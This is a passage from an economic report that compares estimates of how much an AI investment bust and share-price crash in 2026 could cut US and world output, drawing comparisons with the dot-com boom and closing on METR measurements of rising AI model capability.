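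The two estimates seem to differ mainly in how much wealth would disappear, with households responding similarly in both. Gopinath's 2.5 points on a loss of 70 percent of GDP implies that people spend about 3.6 cents less for each dollar they lose. If The Economist had in mind a fall like Econbrowser's, worth about 45 percent of GDP, its rule of thumb implies about 3.5 cents.

Both figures are in the upper half of the range of 1 to 5 cents, and the lower half looks more likely for technology shares. At 2 cents, Gopinath's crash would cost the United States 1.4 percent of GDP rather than 2.5 percent. Kurtenbach reported that the IMF expected US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, so the economy would still grow by about 0.9 percent at 2 cents and would shrink slightly at 3.6 cents. Economists have not settled on an estimate, so it is unclear whether the wealth effect alone could cause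 a recession. A real crash would also reduce investment and tighten credit, which neither calculation includes.

The Economist thought that the loss of consumer spending would far exceed any loss from AI investment, because so many AI chips come from Taiwan. That is reasonable for the United States, but an estimate of world output must also include Taiwan's lost exports.

### Oxford Economics and the IMF's war scenarios

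Oxford Economics looked at a slump in technology rather than a crash in share prices alone. Pringle (2025) reported in Fortune that Adam Slater, its lead economist, expected such a slump to pull US growth below 1 percent in 2026 and lower world output too. Slater said the US economy would have "barely grown" in 2025 without technology spending. If growth would otherwise have been around 2 percent, as it was in 2025, the slump would reduce it by more than one percentage point.

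Slater judged that the United States was less exposed to a technology downturn than it had been in the dot-com crash. His main reservation was that households owned record amounts of shares, which could add to the financial strain.

Both his remark about 2025 and Furman's 92 percent figure subtract technology from past growth, which exaggerates what the country would lose in a slump.

The IMF's severe scenario for the war in the Middle East lowers world output in a single year by about as much as the October AI bust does by 2028. In the April WEO, the IMF (2026) forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 if the fighting ended soon. Growth was 2.5 percent in an adverse scenario based on market conditions in late March, and around 2 percent in the severe scenario, which added shocks to energy supplies, inflation expectations and financial markets.

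The table compares the estimates. Gopinath and The Economist gave no world figure, so their entries are their estimates of the US loss multiplied by the country's 15 percent weight in world output. These entries leave out all effects on other countries.

| Estimate | Date | Assumed shock | Effect on world GDP | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, reference scenario | October 2025, cited January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | 0.4% lower | 2026 |
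| Oxford Economics, in Pringle | October 2025 | US technology slump | Lower, with US growth below 1% | 2026 |
| The Economist | Undated | Share crash on the dot-com scale, household spending only | About 0.2% lower, from a US loss of 1.6% | None given |
| Gopinath, in Axios | May 2026 | Share crash on the dot-com scale, household wealth only | About 0.4% lower, from a US loss of 2.5% | None given |
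| IMF market correction, in Ge | October 2026 | US shares down 20%, tighter credit, productivity gains fail to arrive | 1.1% lower | By 2028 |
| IMF, adverse war scenario | April 2026 | Longer energy disruption | Growth 0.6 points lower | 2026 |
| IMF, severe war scenario | April 2026 | Energy, inflation and financial shocks | Growth about 1.1 points lower | 2026 |

### Why the estimates differ

Gopinath's scenario has the largest fall in share prices but not the largest loss in world output. Her crash is about twice as deep as the IMF's, but its direct effect would lower world output by only about 0.4 percent, because she counted only American shareholders' losses. If other countries lost as much relative to the United States as they do in the IMF's scenario, her crash would lower world output by around 1.5 percent. That estimate is probably too simple, since a loss of wealth affects trade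 less than a collapse in chip orders would.

For every 10 percent fall in share prices, the loss of US GDP works out to about 0.6 percent in both Gopinath's estimate and The Economist's, if their crashes were 39 and 26 percent deep respectively. In the IMF's scenario, the loss is 0.9 percent. The IMF assumed the smallest fall in share prices of the three, but its figure is higher because its economists also allowed for tighter credit, weaker investment and lower productivity.

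Much of the difference between the IMF's two figures may come from the periods they cover. The loss of 0.4 percent is for one year, and the loss of 1.1 percent may be for two. If so, the loss in the later scenario is about 0.55 points a year, roughly a third more than in the earlier one rather than nearly three times as much. The earlier scenario also assumes a "moderate" correction confined to AI shares, whereas the later one assumes a correction across the whole US market.

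Over a longer period, lost productivity would matter more than the crash. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), AI raises growth mainly through investment in the near term and mainly through productivity in the medium term. Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade. That would leave output about 5 percent higher by the mid-2030s, a gain the world would miss entirely if AI failed to raise productivity.

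It is not clear how much of that gain the IMF's baseline already includes. In the IMF's most favourable scenario, world GDP ends up less than 1 percent above the baseline, far short of Georgieva's 5 percent. Either she was describing a much more optimistic case or the baseline already includes a good part of the gain. If the baseline does include it, a lasting failure of AI would eventually cost more than 1.1 percent, and a scenario that stops in 2028 would miss most of the loss.

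As in January, the IMF's baseline already assumed that AI demand would moderate, according to Kurtenbach. The bust scenario therefore covers only the loss beyond that slowdown.

### Several bad events at once

Critics object that severe scenarios combine several misfortunes, each of which might not happen. If a scenario needs three unrelated events, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of all three is under 3 percent. A forecaster can make almost any loss look possible by adding another event, and readers may remember the loss without the conditions it depends on.

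The objection is weaker when one event makes the others likely. If AI companies report poor earnings, their shares fall, they cancel projects and lenders become wary of them. Suppose poor earnings have a 30 percent chance, and two further steps each then have a 70 percent chance. All three would happen about 15 percent of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the IMF published none for its AI scenarios. They illustrate that the chance of a combined shock depends as much on how closely the events are linked as on how many there are.

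Lower productivity is the part of the IMF's bust that fits this chain least well. Poor profits alone could make share prices fall by 20 percent while productivity held up. In that case the loss would probably be smaller than 1.1 percent, and cheaper AI might even help the recovery. Georgieva thought the danger was that people would expect immediate productivity gains and withdraw when they did not come. "Then this becomes our problem," she said, according to 凤凰网. Investors who sold because of a delay could cause a slump even if AI eventually raised productivity.

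Gourinchas doubted the worst outcomes for a different reason. In an October 2025 interview with Reuters, also published by BusinessWorld as *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*, he did not expect a repeat of 2008, when heavy borrowing against property brought down large banks, because shareholders who lose their own money can still pay their debts. That argument was stronger when AI companies were paying for most of their data centres out of earnings than a year later, when Georgieva was warning about how much they had borrowed.

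The IMF's 1.1 percent also probably does not include another jump in oil prices or a sell-off in government bonds, because Box 1.2 covers commodity and bond markets in a separate scenario. Vamvakidis named rising bond yields and cyberattacks as risks alongside an AI correction, and 中财网 reported that a worsening war could by itself take 0.5 points off world growth in 2026. An AI bust that coincided with an oil or bond shock would cause a larger loss than the IMF's figure, though it would also be less likely.

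## The case that the boom is sound or a correction bearable

People who are relaxed about the AI boom tend to make one of two claims. Some think no large correction is due because the investment will pay for itself. Others accept that share prices may fall, but expect the damage to be short-lived and the data centres to be useful afterwards. The two claims need different evidence. Large cash reserves, for example, are evidence that a company is more likely to survive a crash, but not that its data centres will be profitable.

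### Whether the investment will pay off

Optimists often point to the wealth of the companies behind the boom. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said in October 2026 that the largest cloud companies had begun the investment cycle with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网. Companies like Google and Microsoft could absorb losses that would have bankrupted most internet start-ups in 2000.

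Sheth was describing where the companies started, but by late 2026 they were spending more than they brought in. The Chinese business outlet 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026) summarised a Moody's forecast of 30 November for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computing power. Moody's expected the six to invest $800 billion in 2026. Their cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the year to June, which leaves $156 billion, about a fifth of the spending, to come from savings or outside funding. The gap may be a little smaller, because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and cash flow may have grown since June.

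Moody's expected the six to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their cash flow would have to be about 55 percent higher than in the year to June 2026 to cover that. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) similarly forecast that the six largest hyperscalers' combined free operating cash flow would be negative in both years, meaning that their operations would not bring in enough cash to pay for their investment.

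The five largest companies in the Moody's group also had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and a further $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's did not count as debt. About $1 trillion of those commitments was for signed data centre leases that had not yet begun, which are harder for a company to drop than planned purchases. Fortune (2026) reported a February warning from Moody's that commitments on this scale severely limit a company's flexibility if conditions in the AI industry change quickly.

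So the cash argument was stronger at the start of the boom than at the end of 2026, and it mostly supports the claim that a correction would be bearable. To show that no correction is due, one has to show that the investment will earn enough. For a rough estimate of how much that is, suppose that two-thirds of the $800 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, the rest buys buildings and power supply that last 20, and investors want a 10 percent return. The companies would then need about $107 billion a year to replace the equipment, $13 billion for the buildings and power supply, and $80 billion for the investors. That is $200 billion a year after running costs, from the 2026 investment alone. The estimate treats all the money as AI spending, although some of it goes on other things, but it shows why the lifetime of the equipment matters so much.

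Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, spoke at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok on 16 October. According to 凤凰网, he described AI in the long run as a positive supply shock, a change that lets an economy produce more without necessarily pushing up prices. If he is right, companies and households will have more income, and some of it will go to the companies that built the data centres.

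However, the spending comes before the productivity gains. Taipei Times' *Warsh optimistic about US resilience* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Warsh as saying that AI was affecting demand before supply. The investment was adding to inflation in the meantime, and he expected a "very bumpy" path to faster productivity growth. Moody's did not expect AI to raise productivity noticeably across the economy in 2027.

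Warsh also did not say that AI shares were worth their price. According to China Daily's *Fed chief warns of 'bumpy' AI ride as job impact unclear* (2026), he asked, "Who's going to get to make the money?" and what would happen to people who had bet on profits that the structure of the market did not allow. Suppose AI saves a law firm $1 million a year. If only one company sells a good enough model, it can charge nearly that much. If five companies sell equally good ones, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model, and the law firm and its clients keep most of the gain. The economy gains $1 million either way, but the AI company's shareholders do well only if it has few competitors.

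Customers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide, which is the better evidence that the investment is sound. Moody's expected demand for computing to hold up in 2027, while shortages of chips and electricity made data centres slower and more expensive to build. Overbuilding usually leaves capacity unused, and that was not the problem in late 2026. Shortages can still mislead investors, because some of the demand comes from AI developers who pay for computing with money raised from other investors, and that demand would disappear if the funding stopped.

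### The "good bubble"

Christian Keller, head of economics research at Barclays Investment Bank, explained why others were relaxed about a possible correction in a World Economic Forum podcast as the Davos meeting opened in January 2026. He summarized their view as "even if it is a bubble, it's probably a good bubble", but was more cautious himself.

Part of the argument is about who would lose money. Keller said that borrowing for AI was more concentrated than borrowing before the 2008 financial crisis, that households were not borrowing for it, and that banks were not very involved. Gourinchas had made a similar point.

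Keller added that borrowing was increasing, with record debt issuance in the first weeks of 2026, and that the risk would grow the longer this continued. The Moody's figures from November suggest it did, which makes this part of the argument weaker than it was in January. Keller also thought a fall in technology shares would affect almost everyone, if only through their pensions.

The other part of the argument is that overbuilding leaves something useful behind. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers' are on a $1 trillion borrowing* that almost every major boom in capital spending over the past 200 years had ended in bankruptcies and mergers, but had also produced some winners. Many investors in British railways lost heavily after the mania of the 1840s, yet trains still run on many of the lines. Keller's example was the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid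 in the 1990s, which became the basis of the digital economy even though the companies did badly.

Bankruptcy can even make the infrastructure more useful. If a company spends $10 billion on an internet network and goes bankrupt, a buyer might get it for $2 billion. The new owner has to earn a return on only $2 billion, so it can charge much lower prices, in effect subsidized by the original investors, and those prices make new kinds of business possible.

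Some technology executives at Davos made a similar case for electricity. Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, said a bubble that revived investment in the power sector would be a net benefit, according to Axios' *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* (2026). He spoke on the same day as Gourinchas's warning, and said a correction would bring down the whole stock market, including Snowflake's shares. Many of the executives Axios spoke to thought all the investment would prove worthwhile within a few decades.

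The "good bubble" argument may be right, and so may the IMF's 0.4 percent figure, because a benefit that arrives over decades does not reduce the loss of output in the year of the crash. The people who benefit are also often not the people who lost money or work.

### Which parts of a data centre last

Railways and cables were useful after a bust because they last long enough for demand to catch up, even if that takes ten years. The most expensive parts of a railway are its cuttings, bridges and tunnels, which last for generations. Much of the cost of a fibre network is digging the trenches, and the glass in them can carry far more data once engineers replace the equipment at each end.

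Processors become obsolete if they sit idle that long, because newer chips soon do more work for the same electricity. If Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion training campus stood idle for five years and its computing equipment became worthless, about $5.5 billion would be lost. The other $2.7 billion went on land, buildings and power supply, some of which would also need repair.

Of these, the power supply is probably the most valuable to someone else. Power stations, transmission lines and substations last for decades, and nearby factories or homes can use the electricity. A line built to a remote campus is worth less if nobody else wants to move there. The building can house new processors, but later generations may need different cooling. Land keeps its value best, though it is a small part of a data centre's cost.

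This seriously weakens the comparison with railways and fibre but does not defeat it completely. The cables that lay idle in 2001 had never earned anything, whereas most AI processors are used as soon as they are installed. A chip that runs at full capacity for four years before a bust may have paid for itself. Older chips can also do simpler or cheaper work while newer ones train the largest models. Companies also keep the trained models, the software and their engineers' skills, although models go out of date too.

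The reply therefore applies most strongly to equipment bought shortly before a crash. If spending keeps rising until then, as Moody's expected for 2027, the newest and most expensive equipment will make up a large part of the total. The "good bubble" argument is much stronger for the electricity grid than for chips, which account for most of the spending.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026), published three days before the IMF's announcement, reports that 52 percent of economists in the Forum's network expected AI-related US shares to fall within a year and 40 percent expected them to rise. If the shares fell sharply, 74 percent expected widespread effects on the world economy, but 59 percent expected those effects to be short-lived.

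The Forum based its figures on 36 responses collected between 19 November and 3 December 2025. Respondents came from its own community of chief economists, which included people from banks, manufacturers, technology companies and international organisations, so they were not a random sample. Gourinchas and the chief economists of Google and Microsoft were members, so the survey was not entirely independent of the IMF or the AI industry.

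The percentages fit 18 economists who expected a fall, 14 who expected a rise and three who expected no change, so there would have been no majority if one of the 18 had answered differently. The 74 percent result is more solid, at about 26 people to nine.

The economists answered the same questions about other assets, which puts the AI figures in context.

| Asset | Expected a fall within a year | Expected widespread effects from a sharp fall | Expected short-lived effects |
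|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related US shares | 52% | 74% | 59% |
| Other US shares | 29% | 63% | 68% |
| AI-related Chinese shares | 24% | 11% | 82% |
| US dollar | 54% | 66% | 44% |

A majority expected lasting effects only for the dollar. But 41 percent expected them from a fall in US AI shares, more than for any other group of shares in the survey. Effects described as "short-lived" could also still be severe, since a deep recession can be over within a year. The survey is therefore better evidence that a correction would be temporary than that it would be mild.

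Answers to a separate question give some support to Keller's point about banks. Of the economists, 56 percent thought a banking crisis in advanced economies unlikely in the year ahead, and 14 percent thought one likely. They were not asked to assume a crash in AI shares, and might have been gloomier if they had been.

The survey also shows that economists can expect AI to raise productivity and still expect AI shares to fall. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026), reports that roughly four in five expected AI to raise productivity in the United States within two years. Since 52 percent expected AI shares to fall, close to a third must have expected both.

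### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

The IMF, the economists who expect a larger loss and those who are relaxed disagree partly because they make different assumptions about four matters of fact:

- How much does the boom resemble the one that ended in 2000? The IMF's January figure assumes a moderate fall in share prices, and Gopinath's assumes a crash on the dot-com scale.
- Will AI companies earn enough to pay for their equipment before it goes out of date? If they do, there may be no large correction. If they don't, it still matters whether their customers become more productive, because the IMF's 1.1 percent loss assumes disappointing productivity as well as falling shares.
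- Who has lent the money, and could they bear the losses? Keller's case depends on the debt staying with companies that can repay it and largely away from banks. Georgieva's severe scenario starts with heavily indebted AI companies.
- How much could central banks and governments do to help? Gourinchas and Adrian wanted fast interest rate cuts after a crash. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time since 2023, and prices that month were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, as ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported. A central bank that is still fighting inflation may hesitate to cut.

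## How the AI boom compares with the dot-com boom

From October 2025 onwards, Gourinchas compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom, mostly to reassure. AI spending had risen more slowly than spending in the dot-com boom, company earnings were stronger and US shares were less overvalued. By late 2026, AI investment had largely caught up. But shares had become cheaper relative to expected profits, so their safety depended heavily on whether companies earned those profits.

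### The boom and bust of 1995 to 2002

In the late 1990s investors bought shares in almost any company that hoped to make money from the internet, including many with little revenue and no profit. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks. Between the start of 1995 and March 2000 the S&P 500 more than tripled, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose more than sixfold.

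The economy grew fast enough to worry the Federal Reserve. It raised its policy rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, as Gourinchas recalled in *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (October 2025), his foreword to the IMF's World Economic Outlook. The Nasdaq still nearly doubled between the first rate increase and its peak on 10 March 2000.

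By October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78 percent of its value and the S&P 500 had lost 49 percent. Companies owned more computers and network capacity than they needed, and US business investment fell by about 2 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2002, after inflation. The United States was in a shallow recession from March to November 2001, and output for the whole year was about 1 percent higher than in 2000.

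World growth slowed from nearly 5 percent in 2000 to about 2.5 percent in 2001, a drop several times larger than the 0.4 percent in the IMF's reference scenario. The dot-com bust was not the only cause, since oil had been expensive in 2000 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted travel and trade. The recessions in Taiwan and Singapore, which exported electronics, give some support to the IMF's view that Asian exporters would suffer in an AI bust.

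### How Gourinchas's comparison developed

In the October 2025 foreword, Gourinchas pointed out that optimism about a new technology was again raising share prices, investment and household spending. He saw two risks. The boom could continue and push up inflation, forcing central banks to raise interest rates, as in 1999. Or profits could disappoint, which he thought often happened with technologies that affect the whole economy.

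He also thought the AI boom was much smaller. AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4 percent of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent during the dot-com boom from 1995 to 2000, according to IMF data cited in the Reuters interview in Carrier Management.

In a January 2026 blog post for the IMF, he and Adrian wrote that investment in information technology (IT) was about as large a share of GDP as in the dot-com years, but that it had risen more gradually and only accelerated markedly in 2025. The October figures differ because they measured growth in AI-related investment, while the January comparison was about the level of all IT investment, which was already high before ChatGPT.

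The other January comparisons were about share prices. The total value of US shares had grown about as fast relative to GDP as in the 1990s, but price-earnings ratios had risen less because earnings were stronger. The link between these two facts is simple arithmetic:

market value ÷ GDP = (market value ÷ profits) × (profits ÷ GDP)

If listed companies' profits equal 8 percent of GDP and investors pay 20 times profits, the stock market is worth 160 percent of GDP. It can reach 220 percent if investors start paying 27.5 times profits, or if profits grow to 11 percent of GDP while the price-earnings ratio stays at 20. The dot-com boom was closer to the first case, and the AI boom is closer to the second. The second is healthier, but only if the profits last. If competition or higher costs brought profits back to 8 percent of GDP, share prices would have to fall by 27 percent to keep the price-earnings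 ratio at 20.

In October 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also cited profits to distinguish the AI boom from the dot-com boom. He saw the AI boom as built on profitable companies and real economic activity, Fortune reported (Roytburg, 2025).

That is a fair description of the largest companies, but profits alone did not protect shareholders in 2000. Cisco, which sold network equipment, earned more than $2 billion in its 2000 financial year, but its shares lost over 80 percent of their value. Investors had been paying more than 100 times its yearly profits, and its customers then stopped buying. The better argument for AI shares in January 2026 was that investors were paying much less for each dollar of profit. This is probably what Gourinchas meant when he said, in remarks that PYMNTS quoted, that markets had not reached the dot-com level of "frothiness".

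### Whether technology investment was at a record

On 19 January, the IMF made conflicting claims about IT investment's share of US output. It wrote in a blog post that the share was the highest since 2001, but said, according to the IMF transcript, that it was at "an all-time high".

The written version is more likely to be right. "Highest since 2001" implies that the share was at least as high around the end of the dot-com boom, which fits the post's later description of the two levels as "broadly similar". Furman's figure for information-processing equipment and software, 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025, was also a little below the 2000 share of around 4.5 percent.

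Gourinchas may have been thinking of investment adjusted for inflation. A dollar buys far more computing power than it did in 2000, so an inflation-adjusted measure would have passed the dot-com peak long ago. He may also have been speaking loosely.

The difference mattered less by the end of 2026 because investment had kept growing. Furman estimated that the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter. That is slightly above the 1.2 percent that the IMF gave for the whole dot-com boom and more than three times the IMF's October 2025 figure for AI, although Furman's method differs from the IMF's.

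Other comparisons suggest that AI investment is no longer rising gradually. In a chart of investment booms by the investment company Vanguard, AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points between the third and fourth years of its boom, while telecom investment took five to six years to peak at about 1.2 points. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* included a similar warning that the pace of data centre investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom, according to a summary by Yicai.

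### The size of the market in March 2000

The IMF's 2001 figure for the US stock market, 132 percent of GDP, dates from after the dot-com peak. Comparing it with the 226 percent of January 2026 therefore makes the later market look more unusual than it was.

The IMF's figure allows a rough estimate of the ratio at the peak. The S&P 500 was about 33 percent higher on 24 March 2000 than at the end of 2001, and GDP was about 6 percent lower in early 2000 than in 2001. If the 132 percent is for the end of 2001, the ratio at the peak was about 132 × 1.33 × 1.06, or 186 percent. If it is an average for 2001, the result is closer to 180 percent. These estimates assume the whole market moved in line with the S&P 500 and do not account for companies that joined or left the market.

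At the dot-com peak, the market was worth about 180 percent of GDP. The January 2026 market was only about a quarter larger relative to GDP, not 71 percent larger, as a comparison with the 2001 ratio suggests. This weakens the argument that the market's size makes up for its smaller overvaluation. A 40 percent fall from the dot-com peak would have destroyed wealth worth 72 percent of GDP, compared with 45 percent for a 20 percent fall in January 2026. Using the 2001 ratio lowers the first figure to 53 percent and makes the two losses look much closer than they are.

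### How the IMF estimates overvaluation

Economists can only estimate what a share ought to be worth. In the October 2025 GFSR, the IMF's staff started their estimate with the forward price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, which compares share prices with the profits analysts expect over the next 12 months. The ratio was at the 96th percentile, meaning that it had been lower about 96 percent of the time since 1990.

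A high ratio can be reasonable if profits are likely to grow quickly or interest rates are low. The IMF's staff therefore used a model that relates share prices to three things:

- expected growth in earnings
- the equity risk premium, or the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds
- the term premium, or the extra return they want for lending for a long time

Economists can measure each of these in several ways, and the result depends on which measures they choose. The staff ran the model with many combinations of measures, using random samples of weekly data from the previous five years, and got 3,600 estimates of fair value for each date. They averaged the estimates, giving more weight to versions that fitted the data better. The resulting fair ratio was at about the 81st percentile, so the model accounted for most, but not all, of the high price of US shares.

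The IMF put the overvaluation at "about 10 percentage points", which doesn't match the 15-point gap between the 96th and 81st percentiles. It probably means that shares were about 10 percent too expensive, because a chart note describes the model's errors as the percentage difference between actual and fair value. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) also gives about 10 percent, but for shares worldwide, while the chapter gives it for the S&P 500.

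If the January comparison used the same model, "about half" of the dot-com overvaluation implies that US shares were about 20 percent too expensive in the dot-com boom. That looks low for a market that went on to lose half its value. One reason may be that the model uses a five-year sample. By early 2000 the boom had lasted for almost all of the previous five years, so some of its high prices would have counted as normal in the model. An estimate for 2026 could have the same problem, because most of its data come from a period when investors were already excited about AI.

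Fair value also depends on earnings forecasts, so if analysts are too optimistic about AI profits, the estimate of fair value will be too high and shares will look less overvalued than they are. The IMF's estimate suggests that shares were less overvalued than in 2000, but for both reasons it is a weaker guide to how far they might fall.

### A few companies dominate the market

In October 2025, IT companies made up 35 percent of the S&P 500, a similar share to the dot-com years. But seven companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up 33 percent of the index, a concentration the IMF found "substantially higher" than during the dot-com bubble.

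The IMF measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration. If 500 companies each had 0.2 percent of the market, that number would be 500. If seven companies split 33 percent equally and the other 493 split the rest equally, it would be about 61. An investor who owned all 500 would then be about as diversified as someone with 61 equal holdings.

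The increase was much smaller in the main European, Japanese and Chinese indices that the IMF examined. But investors elsewhere could not easily avoid the American companies, because the United States made up nearly 55 percent of the world's stock market value, up from 30 percent two decades earlier, according to the IMF's *Rising Financial Stability Risks*.

Concentration determines how much a problem at a few companies affects everyone else, but it does not by itself make a fall more likely. If the seven companies lost 40 percent of their value and no other share price changed, the S&P 500 would fall by about 13 percent. The seven also have other businesses, such as phones, advertising and online shopping, so they are less dependent on AI than their share of the index suggests.

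The sell-off in early November 2026 stayed mostly within AI. Yardeni (2026) reported in *US MARKETS CALL* that the Nasdaq entered a correction, which traders usually define as a 10 percent fall from a recent high. Yardeni attributed the sell-off to fears of a political backlash against data centres after the Democrats won control of Congress. The equal-weight S&P 500, which counts every company the same regardless of size, stayed near its record. The largest AI companies therefore probably lost some weight in the ordinary index, but a single week would not have undone much of the concentration that the IMF found.

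### Valuations in late 2026

US shares became cheaper relative to expected earnings during 2026. On 5 November the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio was 17.7, its lowest in three years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Share prices had risen 7 percent since the start of the year and earnings estimates had risen 34 percent, which implies that the ratio was about 22 in January.

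Most of the decline came before the November sell-off. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026), which drew on Yardeni's research firm, reported that the ratio had fallen 13.5 percent by 21 October, when the index was still up 13.3 percent for the year.

| Measure | Dot-com boom | When Gourinchas compared them | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in technology investment, % of GDP | 1.2, from 1995 to 2000 | Under 0.4 since 2022 (October 2025) | About 1.3 above trend, on Furman's measure |
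| Forward price-earnings ratio, S&P 500 | About 25 at the peak | About 22 (January 2026) | 17.7 |
| Value of US shares, % of GDP | About 180 at the peak | 226 (January 2026) | Probably similar to January |

The last row is an estimate. Share prices rose 7 percent between January and early November, and nominal GDP probably grew by almost as much, so the ratio between them can't have changed much. The market was therefore about as large relative to the economy as when Gourinchas gave his warning, but investors expected companies to earn much higher profits.

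The forward price-to-earnings ratio of 17.7 was below the averages for the previous five years (19.8) and ten years (19.1), but about the same as the 15-year average of 17.6. The Federal Reserve found that the ratio was still above its long-run median and that the equity risk premium was near the low end of its historical range. Investors who pay $17.70 for each dollar of expected profit get an earnings yield of 5.6 percent, compared with 4.5 percent when they pay $22, but government bonds also paid more by late 2026. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) warned that higher bond yields could push down the value of AI companies. The fall in the ratio therefore can't simply be subtracted from the IMF's 10 percent to show that shares were no longer overvalued.

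Shares still looked expensive by another common measure, the Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Averaging smooths out unusually good and bad years, but it also makes shares look expensive when profits have grown quickly. If profits grew by 10 percent a year for a decade, a market at 20 times its latest profits would have a Shiller ratio of about 30. The ratio deserves more weight if AI profits prove temporary. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, interpreted a high reading as a sign of lower long-term returns, not an imminent crash.

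The forward ratio has the opposite weakness, because it relies on profits that companies have not yet earned. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that valuations in November depended on "very ambitious" earnings expectations for AI companies. Over the past 25 years, analysts forecasting a year ahead overestimated S&P 500 earnings by an average of 5.9 percent, according to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). An error of that size would raise the ratio from 17.7 to about 18.7, still below its ten-year average.

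A recession would cause a much larger forecasting error. S&P 500 companies' operating earnings fell by about 30 percent in 2001. If profits came in 30 percent below the November 2026 forecasts, investors would have paid about 25 times earnings, roughly the same as at the dot-com peak.

### What the dot-com bust can predict

The dot-com boom is a poor guide to when share prices might fall. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had made shares too expensive. The S&P 500 doubled over the next three years or so, and even at its lowest point in the bust that followed, in October 2002, it was slightly higher than on the day he spoke.

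The timing can't be determined from interest rates either. The Federal Reserve's increase in September 2026 resembles the start of its increases in June 1999, but shares rose for another nine months after June 1999. In Vanguard's chart, investment in railways, cars and telecoms peaked around the fifth or sixth year. If AI followed the same pattern, investment would peak around 2028. But these are only three booms, and AI investment has risen faster than they did. In October 2025, Gourinchas told reporters he didn't think anyone could be sure whether a correction would follow, according to Quartz.

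Small corrections do not reliably signal the end of a boom. The Nasdaq fell sharply twice during the AI boom before November 2026, after the US tariff announcements of April 2025 and after the start of the Iran war, and Yardeni noted that it recovered quickly both times. The IMF, however, thought that high valuations made markets more sensitive to bad news, and it considered the two-day fall in April 2025 "quite large".

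The dot-com bust is more useful for thinking about how far prices could fall, though it does not provide a single estimate. If US shares were 20 percent overvalued in 2000, a return to fair value would have meant a fall of only 17 percent. The S&P 500 fell by 49 percent, largely because profits also fell, which lowered fair value. A 30 percent drop in profits combined with the end of a 20 percent overvaluation gives a fall of about 42 percent, which is most of the actual decline.

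The same calculation with a 10 percent overvaluation gives a fall of about 36 percent, so halving the overvaluation makes little difference if profits fall as much as they did in 2001. If profits hold up, removing a 10 percent overvaluation would lower share prices by only 9 percent. The calculation leaves out changes in interest rates and panic selling, but it suggests that Gourinchas's most reassuring comparison, on overvaluation, matters less than whether AI companies can keep earning what investors expect.

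## Whether AI profits and productivity gains are arriving

By late 2026 AI models could do much longer and harder tasks than when Gourinchas gave his warning in January, and the companies selling AI and the chips it runs on were taking in far more money. It was less clear how much of that money the AI developers would keep as profit. US statistics showed little sign that AI had made the wider economy more productive.

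A model can improve before businesses find good uses for it, and businesses can find good uses for it while its developer loses money.

### Why productivity gains might not protect share prices

The April 2026 WEO separates profits from productivity more clearly than the January remarks did. The IMF warned that stronger competition could lower expectations of "viable markups", which could reduce investment and set off an abrupt market correction "even if productivity gains are realized".

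A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. An AI company that carried out a million tasks a month at $10 each, with computing costs of $4 per task, would have $6 million left for research, equipment and shareholders. If rivals then forced the price down to $5 and customers responded by buying three million tasks, the company would have only $3 million left, although its customers would be getting three times as much work done. Investors who had counted on $6 million would sell their shares, and the company would have less reason to order new data centres.

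Similarly, after the dot-com boom, US output per hour rose by about 4 percent in 2002, a strong year for productivity, while the Nasdaq was falling to its post-boom low.

### How fast AI models improved

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

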